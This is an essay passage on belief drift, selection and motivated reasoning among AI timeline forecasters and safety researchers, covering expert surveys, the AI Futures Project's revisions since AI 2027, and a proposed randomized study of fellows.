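The psychologists may have done better than the hedgehogs because they were judging other people's findings. They also had clearer evidence, since a replication with thousands of participants is harder to explain away than one election. Privacy is a less likely reason, because Tetlock's experts did not face public embarrassment either. Some participants probably guessed what the study was about and tried to look open-minded.

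Protzko and Simons (2019), in *How do scientists update their beliefs?*, came closer to testing personal involvement. They questioned scientists who were running replications before they collected data, after they saw their own results, and after they saw everyone's. A later abstract, *How do Researchers Update Their Beliefs?*, reports that the 214 scientists changed their minds too much. When a result was not statistically significant, their belief in the hypothesis fell sharply, and the size of the effect had little influence. These scientists had worked on the test and not on the original claim, so effort justification might have made them trust its result. The statistical error of treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect would also explain the overreaction.

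Such habits can produce errors that look like stubbornness. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) gave researchers sets of four experiments testing one theory, and many underestimated the evidence in its favour when at least one result was significant. If each experiment has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, two significant results out of four are about 28 times as likely when the theory is true as when it is false, although they look like a draw. In *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?*, a preregistered experiment, academics gave too much weight to whichever study they read last, rather than clinging to the first.

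### Skill with numbers

One hypothesis is that ability makes bias worse, because clever people are better at finding fault with evidence they dislike. Kahan and colleagues (2017) tested this by showing American adults a small table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 improved and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 improved and 21 got worse. The improvement rate was lower with the cream (75%) than without it (84%), but someone who looked only at the largest number might think the cream worked.

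Numerate people were better at noticing this. Other participants saw the same figures presented as crime rates in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The numerate people in this group did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Highly numerate partisans were about 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the data supported their side than if it contradicted their side. Among less numerate partisans, the gap was about 25 points.

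Later studies have not supported the claim that partisan bias grows with numeracy. Connor and colleagues (2020) ran a preregistered version of the experiment about immigration with 746 Western Europeans. Participants' politics affected how they read the figures, but the most numerate were not the most polarised. A larger preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) also did not find the claimed effect, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numeracy and partisan bias in a large American probability sample. The earlier studies that McDiarmid reviewed were already mixed, with some linking analytical skill to more self-serving judgements and others finding no link.

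People therefore do seem to read data with a partisan bias, but it seems doubtful that mathematical ability amplifies that bias. A machine-learning engineer's skill with statistics is no reason to distrust their opinion of AI risk, though it offers little protection against bias either.

### When experience improves judgement

Some experts have excellent intuitions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters make good decisions in seconds, tried to work out when to trust them. They agreed that intuitions are trustworthy only if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Chess players meet these conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead do not. Confidence is a poor guide to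 whether an intuition is right, because people feel sure when a story is coherent, even if they have had no chance to learn.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he examined patients' tongues with his fingers without washing his hands in between, and so infected them himself.

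Long-range AI forecasting meets these conditions only in part. It has some regularities to draw on, such as the steady relation between the computing power used to train a model and how well the model predicts text. Engineers who run experiments every week also get plenty of practice at guessing which will work, and they learn the answer within days. But nobody has had practice at predicting an AI takeover, and a forecast about the next decade may take that long to check. Engineers may wrongly extend their justified confidence about next week's experiment to a question on which they have had no feedback.

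The researcher gets another kind of feedback within months, in the form of grants, citations and invitations. But she receives these for work that colleagues find useful or convincing, and those colleagues often share her assumptions. The columnist's readers reward scepticism in the same way.

Expertise can improve some long-range forecasts. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Both subjects change slowly, so the status quo is usually a good guess. Short AI timelines are forecasts of rapid change, so even the nuclear weapons result is poor evidence that expertise helps with them.

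### Six factors, each shaded by 10%

Forecasters without a long record to learn from often break the question into steps and multiply the estimates for each step. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but it also lets a small bias affect several estimates.

In the 1990s, a consultant assessed the cost-effectiveness of a new medical device for the start-up developing it. The company paid well and provided good dinners and pleasant trips, but it never applied pressure and had no right to review the results before publication. About ten years later, the consultant reread the published article and saw that nearly every choice had slightly favoured the device. The consultant had not noticed this at the time, recalling, "I truly thought I was being 'objective.'" The peer reviewers had not noticed either, because each estimate was reasonable by itself.

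Suppose a result is the product of six factors and the analyst shades each one upwards by 10%. The product rises by

1.1⁶ − 1 ≈ 77%

Suppose an AI takeover requires six things to go wrong, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it. The overall probability is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. A worried researcher who puts every step at 77% gets 21%, while an engineer who puts every step at 63% gets 6%. Their overall estimates differ more than threefold, although each is only seven points away from 70% at every step.

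If the errors were honest, with each factor equally likely to be 10% too high or 10% too low, most of them would cancel, and the product would typically be off by about 25%.

This makes the small effects in earlier experiments more important. Preparing one side of a debate shifted factual beliefs by perhaps 3.6 percentage points, a relative increase of about 7% for a probability near 50%. If a forecast multiplied six such probabilities and each was raised by that much, the product would rise by about half.

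An estimate can be too favourable even if nobody wanted it to be. An organisation that compares twenty projects and picks the one that looks best will tend to have overestimated that project's value, even if its errors are random. For the same reason, a researcher who chose her scenario because its leverage looked highest has probably overestimated that leverage. An old estimate that proves too generous therefore does not by itself show that its author wanted a favourable result.

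The direction of the separate choices is more revealing. If the errors were unbiased and independent, all six would favour the analyst's preferred answer only once in 64 cases. A reviewer who asks whether each number is defensible will miss this pattern, as the consultant's reviewers did. Marking which conclusion each factor favours would make the pattern easier to see, but it is better to have a colleague who does not know what the factors are for estimate them first.

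## Timeline beliefs among AI forecasters and safety researchers

AI experts disagree sharply about when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and their views differ partly by where they work. Surveys can measure these differences but seldom show the reasons for them. Belief drift is easier to study in the records of a few forecasters who have published dated estimates for years and explained each change.

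### A survey of 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements about advanced AI. Several statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control.

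| Average agreement (1–5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

On the first statement, safety researchers and academics differ by about 1.4 standard deviations. In the debating tournaments, people who had prepared opposite sides differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Drift would have to be nearly six times as strong as in the tournaments to explain the whole gap. Years of work might change beliefs that much, but selection would produce a gap of this size much more easily.

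The averages for safety researchers are also unreliable, because only about ten answered, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey. About 10% of the 1,090 people invited took part, and Field warns that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

Field found that people who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were less likely to see AI as just a tool. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but worried people also have more reason to read it. The safety researchers were also less familiar with some machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could similarly argue that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work.

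In a small experiment within the survey, participants read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Participants' opinions barely changed, and the passages did not differ significantly in their effects. However, 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so Field could reliably have detected only differences of around 0.8 standard deviations or larger. The result does not rule out the smaller effects found in research on self-persuasion, and reading an argument is a weaker test than having to produce one.

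Much larger surveys have covered researchers who had published at major AI conferences. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was about 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Most of these researchers did not work on safety, so the move towards earlier dates is not limited to people who have built careers on them. In 2023, the median date for the automation of all occupations was 2116, almost seventy years after the date for machines that could do every task better. Because wording affects answers this much, readers could easily mistake the effect of a changed question for a change in belief. Both surveys also predate the rapid progress of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what AI researchers believe now.

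### A gap on the first day

To see how large a gap selection alone can produce, suppose 1,000 AI researchers hold these credences in short timelines, and the 100 with the highest credences then take jobs in AI safety.

| Credence in short timelines | Researchers | Join AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 200 | 0 |
| 20% | 300 | 0 |
| 5% | 400 | 0 |

The average across all 1,000 is 20%. On the first day in their new jobs, the safety researchers average 60% and everyone else averages

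(200 × 30 + 300 × 20 + 400 × 5) / 900 ≈ 16%

The gap is 44 percentage points, and nobody has changed their mind or done a day's work.

Real careers do not sort people this neatly, but weaker sorting still produces a large gap. Suppose 30% of the most convinced group join the field, along with 10%, 5% and 2% of the successively less convinced groups. The field then has 73 members with an average credence of about 38%, while those outside it average about 19%. This 19-point gap is several times larger than the drift that the experiments in earlier sections would predict.

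Selection on this scale could also hide drift. If the 73 members later drifted upwards by 3 points, a survey would find a gap of 22 points but could not show that 3 of those points came from the work.

Asking the same people twice does not fully solve the problem, because imprecise first answers can hide a real drift in belief or create the appearance of one. If a fellowship favours applicants who say that timelines are short, some of those it admits will have given an unusually high probability of short timelines that day. Their later answers will tend to be lower even if their opinion hasn't changed, and this drop could hide a real upward drift of 3 points.

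### Why a motive can look like a prior

In Field's survey, people's hopes for AGI matched their beliefs about controlling it. Those who wanted AGI built soon tended to agree that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, averaging 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it built. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, since someone eager for AGI would like it to be controllable. Ordinary reasoning would too, since someone who thinks AI is easy to switch off has less reason to delay it.

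The political scientist Andrew Little formalised this ambiguity in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, which considers people who want to be accurate but would also like a particular answer to be true. He proved that, in a standard model of such people, each has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person who has no such wish but has a different prior (their credence before the evidence), and who ends up with identical beliefs whatever evidence arrives.

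The proof is easiest to follow in odds. An honest person multiplies their prior odds by the strength of the evidence. A motivated person also multiplies by a third number, which stands for how much they would like the claim to be true:

final odds = prior odds × evidence × motive

In the table, a motive multiplies one researcher's odds by 2.25, while the other researcher has no motive. Because the order of multiplication does not matter, an observer can multiply the first researcher's prior odds by this factor and call the product a different prior.

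| Credence in short timelines | Motivated researcher | Honest researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Prior without any motive | 10% | 20% |
| Stated before the new evidence | 20% | 20% |
| After evidence three to one in favour | 43% | 43% |
| After further evidence two to one against | 27% | 27% |

Someone who saw only the last three rows could not tell which researcher was which. How safety researchers and sceptics react to the same news therefore cannot show which of them is biased, or that either is unbiased. A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule in every revision might still have started from an estimate that suited them.

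Despite the proof, experimenters can still detect motivated reasoning. They can assign the motive at random, so that both groups have the same priors on average, or they can choose evidence for which the honest response is known. Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020) uses the second method. Each participant answers a factual question with a number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then get a message saying that the true answer is higher or lower, without knowing whether the source is reliable.

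A participant reasoning honestly can learn nothing about the source from the message. They thought "higher" and "lower" equally likely, so a truthful source and a lying one were equally likely to send either message. Other common errors, such as clinging to one's prior or reacting too little to evidence, therefore cannot make participants trust the source more when it sends the message they prefer, so if they do trust it more, a motive must be the cause. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) summarises Thaler's results as showing that participants did tend to trust messages that moved them in the direction they wanted.

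The same test would work for AI researchers if it used questions with known answers, such as how well a recent system did on an obscure benchmark. A safety researcher and a sceptical columnist could each give a median estimate of the score, then judge how far to trust a message that the real score was higher or lower. If the researcher trusted "higher" more than "lower" and the columnist did the reverse, both would be favouring the answer that suited them.

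Little and Nunnari developed another test, based on the idea that the order in which an honest person receives information should not affect what they conclude. They ran two preregistered experiments using American ballot propositions. In one, participants learned which party tended to support a proposition either before or after reading reasons for and against it. People who wanted their own party to be right should have read the reasons less fairly if they already knew its position, but the order made no difference.

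In the other experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the information, the two sides differed by about 7 percentage points in how likely they said they were to vote for it. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 points. Little and Nunnari saw few signs that strong partisans or people with particular prior beliefs were more susceptible, and tentatively concluded that the situation matters more than the person.

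If this carries over to AI, having to argue for a camp's view biases people more than belonging to the camp does. An engineer who considers herself an optimist about AI but never defends the view may read the evidence more fairly than one who has to give talks defending it.

### Revisions since *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously worked at OpenAI. Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent, both in 2027. That was the single most likely year in Kokotajlo's forecast (his *mode*), and the team's medians were somewhat later.

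The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and his colleague Eli Lifland's median AGI forecasts with the dates they made them, and later posts add newer forecasts. The table shows the date by which each thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

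| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | *AI 2027* published |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 | Corrections to their model; signs that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Lifland: the new model, adjusted by judgement |
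| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in AI programming |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods based on programmers' speed and company revenue |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the team | (same) | Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research |

The April 2026 change combined measurement with judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) relied mainly on *time horizons*, the length of programming task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The evaluation organisation METR had published an improved version of these measurements and added new AI models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

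Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years of work to one, citing the "impressiveness" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On a steady trend, cutting the requirement to a third saves about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. His median for that milestone moved by about a year and a half, so roughly a third of the shift came from this judgement. If he had a bias towards short timelines, it could affect his forecast more easily through this judgement than through METR's figures. But the model may simply have been impressive, and an expert's impression of a new system is still evidence.

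The November change was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a large effect by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

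They all now expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

A surprise like this should change minds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speed-up of 1.7 has a 40% chance of appearing by November 2026 if timelines are short and a 4% chance if they are long. It is then ten times as likely in the first case, and a researcher who began at 20% should move to

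0.2 × 10 / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 71%

A sceptic who began at 2% should move to about 17%. By this calculation, the researcher would have been biased if she had not raised her credence, though an outsider who saw it more than triple in a season might suspect panic or group loyalty. The sceptic can justify staying at 2% only by arguing that the speed-up is no more likely under short timelines, or that METR's estimate is wrong.

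People outside the group reacted to the same report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics remain. When people with different careers change their forecasts in the same direction at the same time, new evidence is a better explanation than drift, which should act slowly and differ from person to person. However, many of these people read and talk to one another, so their changes may not be independent.

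The November forecast uses several methods, but they are less independent than they look. Most extend recent trends, and they put the arrival of such AI between February 2027 and mid-2028. Some use Anthropic's reports of how much AI speeds up its staff, which Lifland and colleagues acknowledge may be too optimistic. If staff at an AI company overrate their product, even an honest forecaster who uses their figures will repeat the error. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues argue that fast timelines make a pause in AI development extremely urgent. A group that campaigns for a pause has some motive to find the situation urgent, although its findings may equally be the reason it campaigns.

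### What the lengthening shows

From April 2025 to January 2026, both forecasters moved the other way, toward later dates. Kokotajlo moved by more than two years and Lifland by about four, while *AI 2027* was making them famous for forecasting a near date. If sunk commitment had strongly influenced them, they should have resisted the change. Newspapers reported it as a retreat, and some exaggerated it by comparing the mode of the old forecast with the median of a new one.

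Timelines may have lengthened more than the evidence required. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's leap from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Kokotajlo's median for AGI in January was later still, at December 2030, partly because the group expected the growth of computing power to slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, but they argued against using the average over individual predictions, which would have given a higher figure of 75%. With more data, they later raised their overall estimate to about 75%.

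An earlier episode is harder to explain by drift. The group began drafting the scenario in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 and Lifland's was 2038. Tetlock's experts raised their probabilities after imagining futures in detail, so spending more than a year writing about a 2027 takeoff should have drawn both men towards that date. By publication, Lifland's median had moved forward to 2031, but Kokotajlo's had moved back to 2028. Colleagues who shared evidence and gave some weight to each other's opinions would be expected to converge in this way.

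The work already done on the project affected the scenario more than the forecast. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander explains that the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and because "it would be annoying to change". Like the students who finished the radar-proof aircraft, the team continued with an earlier plan without needing to become more confident in it.

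Because they had published probability distributions, these forecasters could also move their medians more easily than someone who had promised AGI in 2027.

Forecasters who lengthen their timelines may still be biased. In the table of two researchers, both lowered their credence when the evidence turned, but the motivated one, who went from 43% to 27%, was still higher than she would have been without the motive. Kokotajlo and Lifland's revisions are evidence against the idea that they respond only to welcome news, as Tetlock's hedgehogs nearly did. But the revisions don't show whether both would have forecast later dates throughout if they had spent those years in another profession.

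### Borrowed opinions

In mid-2024, Lifland moved his median forecast from 2038 to 2035. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly because he had been spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Three years earlier, he had discounted such people's views because he thought the field either attracts people who expect AI soon or biases them towards expecting it.

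Few forecasters admit to anything similar. Lifland's median fell by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. The shift he links to the company he kept explains at most three of those years, or about a tenth. He attributes several of the others to evidence, including unexpectedly good results on mathematics tests. These are his own recollections, though, and people may remember a benchmark score more readily than a lunchtime conversation.

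Being influenced by colleagues is sometimes reasonable. Kokotajlo lengthened his timelines after talking to Greenblatt, and in April 2026 the group gave a little weight to respected researchers at AI companies who kept predicting early automation. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected automation by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so it must count slightly in its favour that some people there do expect it.

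Researchers who update on their colleagues' views can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a researcher gives short timelines a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and three colleagues tell her that timelines are short. If each has separate evidence strong enough to double the odds, she should end at 8 to 4, or 67%. If all three are repeating one report of that strength, she should double the odds only once, to 2 to 4, or 33%. The conversations would sound much the same in both cases. In a small field where everyone has read the same report, honest people could talk one another into more confidence than any of them would have reached alone. Sceptics who mostly read other sceptics face the same problem.

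If forecasters publish two numbers, one based on their own reasoning and another that takes other people's opinions into account, colleagues can combine the first numbers without counting anyone's opinion twice. The AI Futures Project takes a related approach, publishing its models' output separately from its "all-things-considered" forecasts so readers can see whether the forecasters' judgement makes the dates earlier or later. In January 2026, Lifland's judgement made his forecast for automated programming about 1.5 years later than the model's and his forecast for AGI about 1.5 years earlier. Someone determined to reach an early date would be unlikely to move the automated programming forecast later.

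### What each side stands to lose

Beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive are separate from beliefs about how dangerous it will be, and the pressures on these beliefs differ from one job to another. People arguing about bias often combine them into a single scale of concern, from relaxed to worried.

| | Would suit them on the date | Would suit them on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher focused on short timelines | Soon, because her work then matters more | Serious, for the same reason, though she would much rather it were not |
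| Engineer at an AI company | Soon, because the product then succeeds | Slight, because the engineer is helping to build it |
| Sceptical columnist | Late | Slight |

A safety researcher and a company engineer may therefore agree that powerful AI is close, but because each has a reason to want to think so, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems. The engineer and the columnist could likewise agree that the danger is small because each wants to think so.

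Money is the most obvious motive on both sides. A safety charity may raise donations more easily when people are alarmed, and an AI company may find it harder to sell a product that people fear. The financial pressure on a person's beliefs depends on what they would gain or lose by changing their mind, so comparing salaries does not settle who is more biased. Suppose a safety researcher earns $150,000 a year and would earn $250,000 more if she stopped believing in the danger and moved to an AI company. She has a financial reason to become sceptical, although giving up the higher salary might strengthen her belief through effort justification. A founder with $20 million in shares who would feel obliged to resign if the danger seemed real has a large financial reason not to believe in it.

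Other losses may matter more to both the researcher and the founder. The researcher's friendships, reputation and sense of doing something important may all depend on the problem being urgent. A near deadline can also make her work more absorbing, and she would lose that if timelines turned out to be long. The founder may have persuaded friends to leave good jobs.

Field's survey gives little sign that industry pay makes people dismissive of catastrophic risks. Industry staff agreed slightly more than academics that these risks are overstated, by 0.3 points on the five-point scale. The sample included only 18 industry staff, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. Industry staff were also the group least inclined to say that safety work wastes time. Those who had become most worried may already have left for safety jobs, in which case the survey would miss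 part of any effect.

Having a motive to believe something does not make the belief false, so either the founder who thinks the product is safe or the researcher who thinks it is unsafe could be right. Accusations of bias are most useful when the accuser proposes a check they would also accept themselves, such as publishing a dated forecast or having an outsider grade it.

### A study that could detect drift

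To separate drift from selection and learning, a study would need to record people's beliefs before they entered the field and then randomly assign what they worked on. Careers are hard to assign at random, but fellowship programmes that train new AI safety researchers could run such a study with few changes by randomly assigning projects that last several months.

Every applicant would first give probabilities for AI arriving within three years, within ten, and later or never. An outside team would collect the answers and hide them from whoever selects the fellows, so applicants would have no reason to give a fashionable number. Applicants would also predict several events due within a year, such as benchmark scores.

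Fellows willing to work on either topic would then be randomly assigned to spend six months on problems that matter mainly if timelines are short or on problems that matter mainly if they are long. Both groups would get the same reading list and attend the same talks. Following Little and Nunnari, half of each group would learn their project before working through the reading list and half afterwards. If the two groups' timeline beliefs ended further apart among fellows told beforehand than among those told afterwards, the assignment must have affected how they read the evidence.

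The researchers would ask participants, including those who had left the field, for the same probabilities again after six months, one year and two years. They would compare the two groups with each other, because news such as METR's report would probably raise the probabilities given by both.

The groups' answers could still differ because of what they learned on the job, but their predictions about the coming year would help distinguish learning from drift. If the short-timelines group had learned more about the pace of AI progress, it should predict the next benchmark scores more accurately. If it was no more accurate but had become more confident that AI would arrive soon, drift would be the better explanation. The groups could also exchange their best evidence at the end and answer again. A gap caused by unequal information should then shrink, whereas the debaters' gap in factual beliefs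 largely remained after they had heard the other side for an hour.

The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, an ordinary comparison needs about 250 people in each group. Adjusting for each person's first answer would reduce this to about 130 per group if first and later answers have a correlation of 0.7. A programme that admitted 50 fellows a year would need five years to fill both groups, though several programmes together could do it in one or two. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would require about 800 people per group, which may be more than the field could supply.

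A few additions would show which mechanism was responsible. Half of each group could regularly write about leverage, as in the test of self-perception suggested earlier. Some fellows could write essays arguing that their scenario is likely, while others do technical work that assumes it without defending it. If only the essay writers' beliefs shifted, self-persuasion would be the most likely cause.

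The same design would work for people on the other sides. An AI company could randomly assign willing new engineers to build products or to look for dangerous behaviour in them, then ask both groups a year later how likely a disaster is. An editor could randomly assign undecided journalists to write several sceptical articles or several about rapid progress. These studies would also need to record participants' opinions in advance, preferably before anyone knew their assignment.
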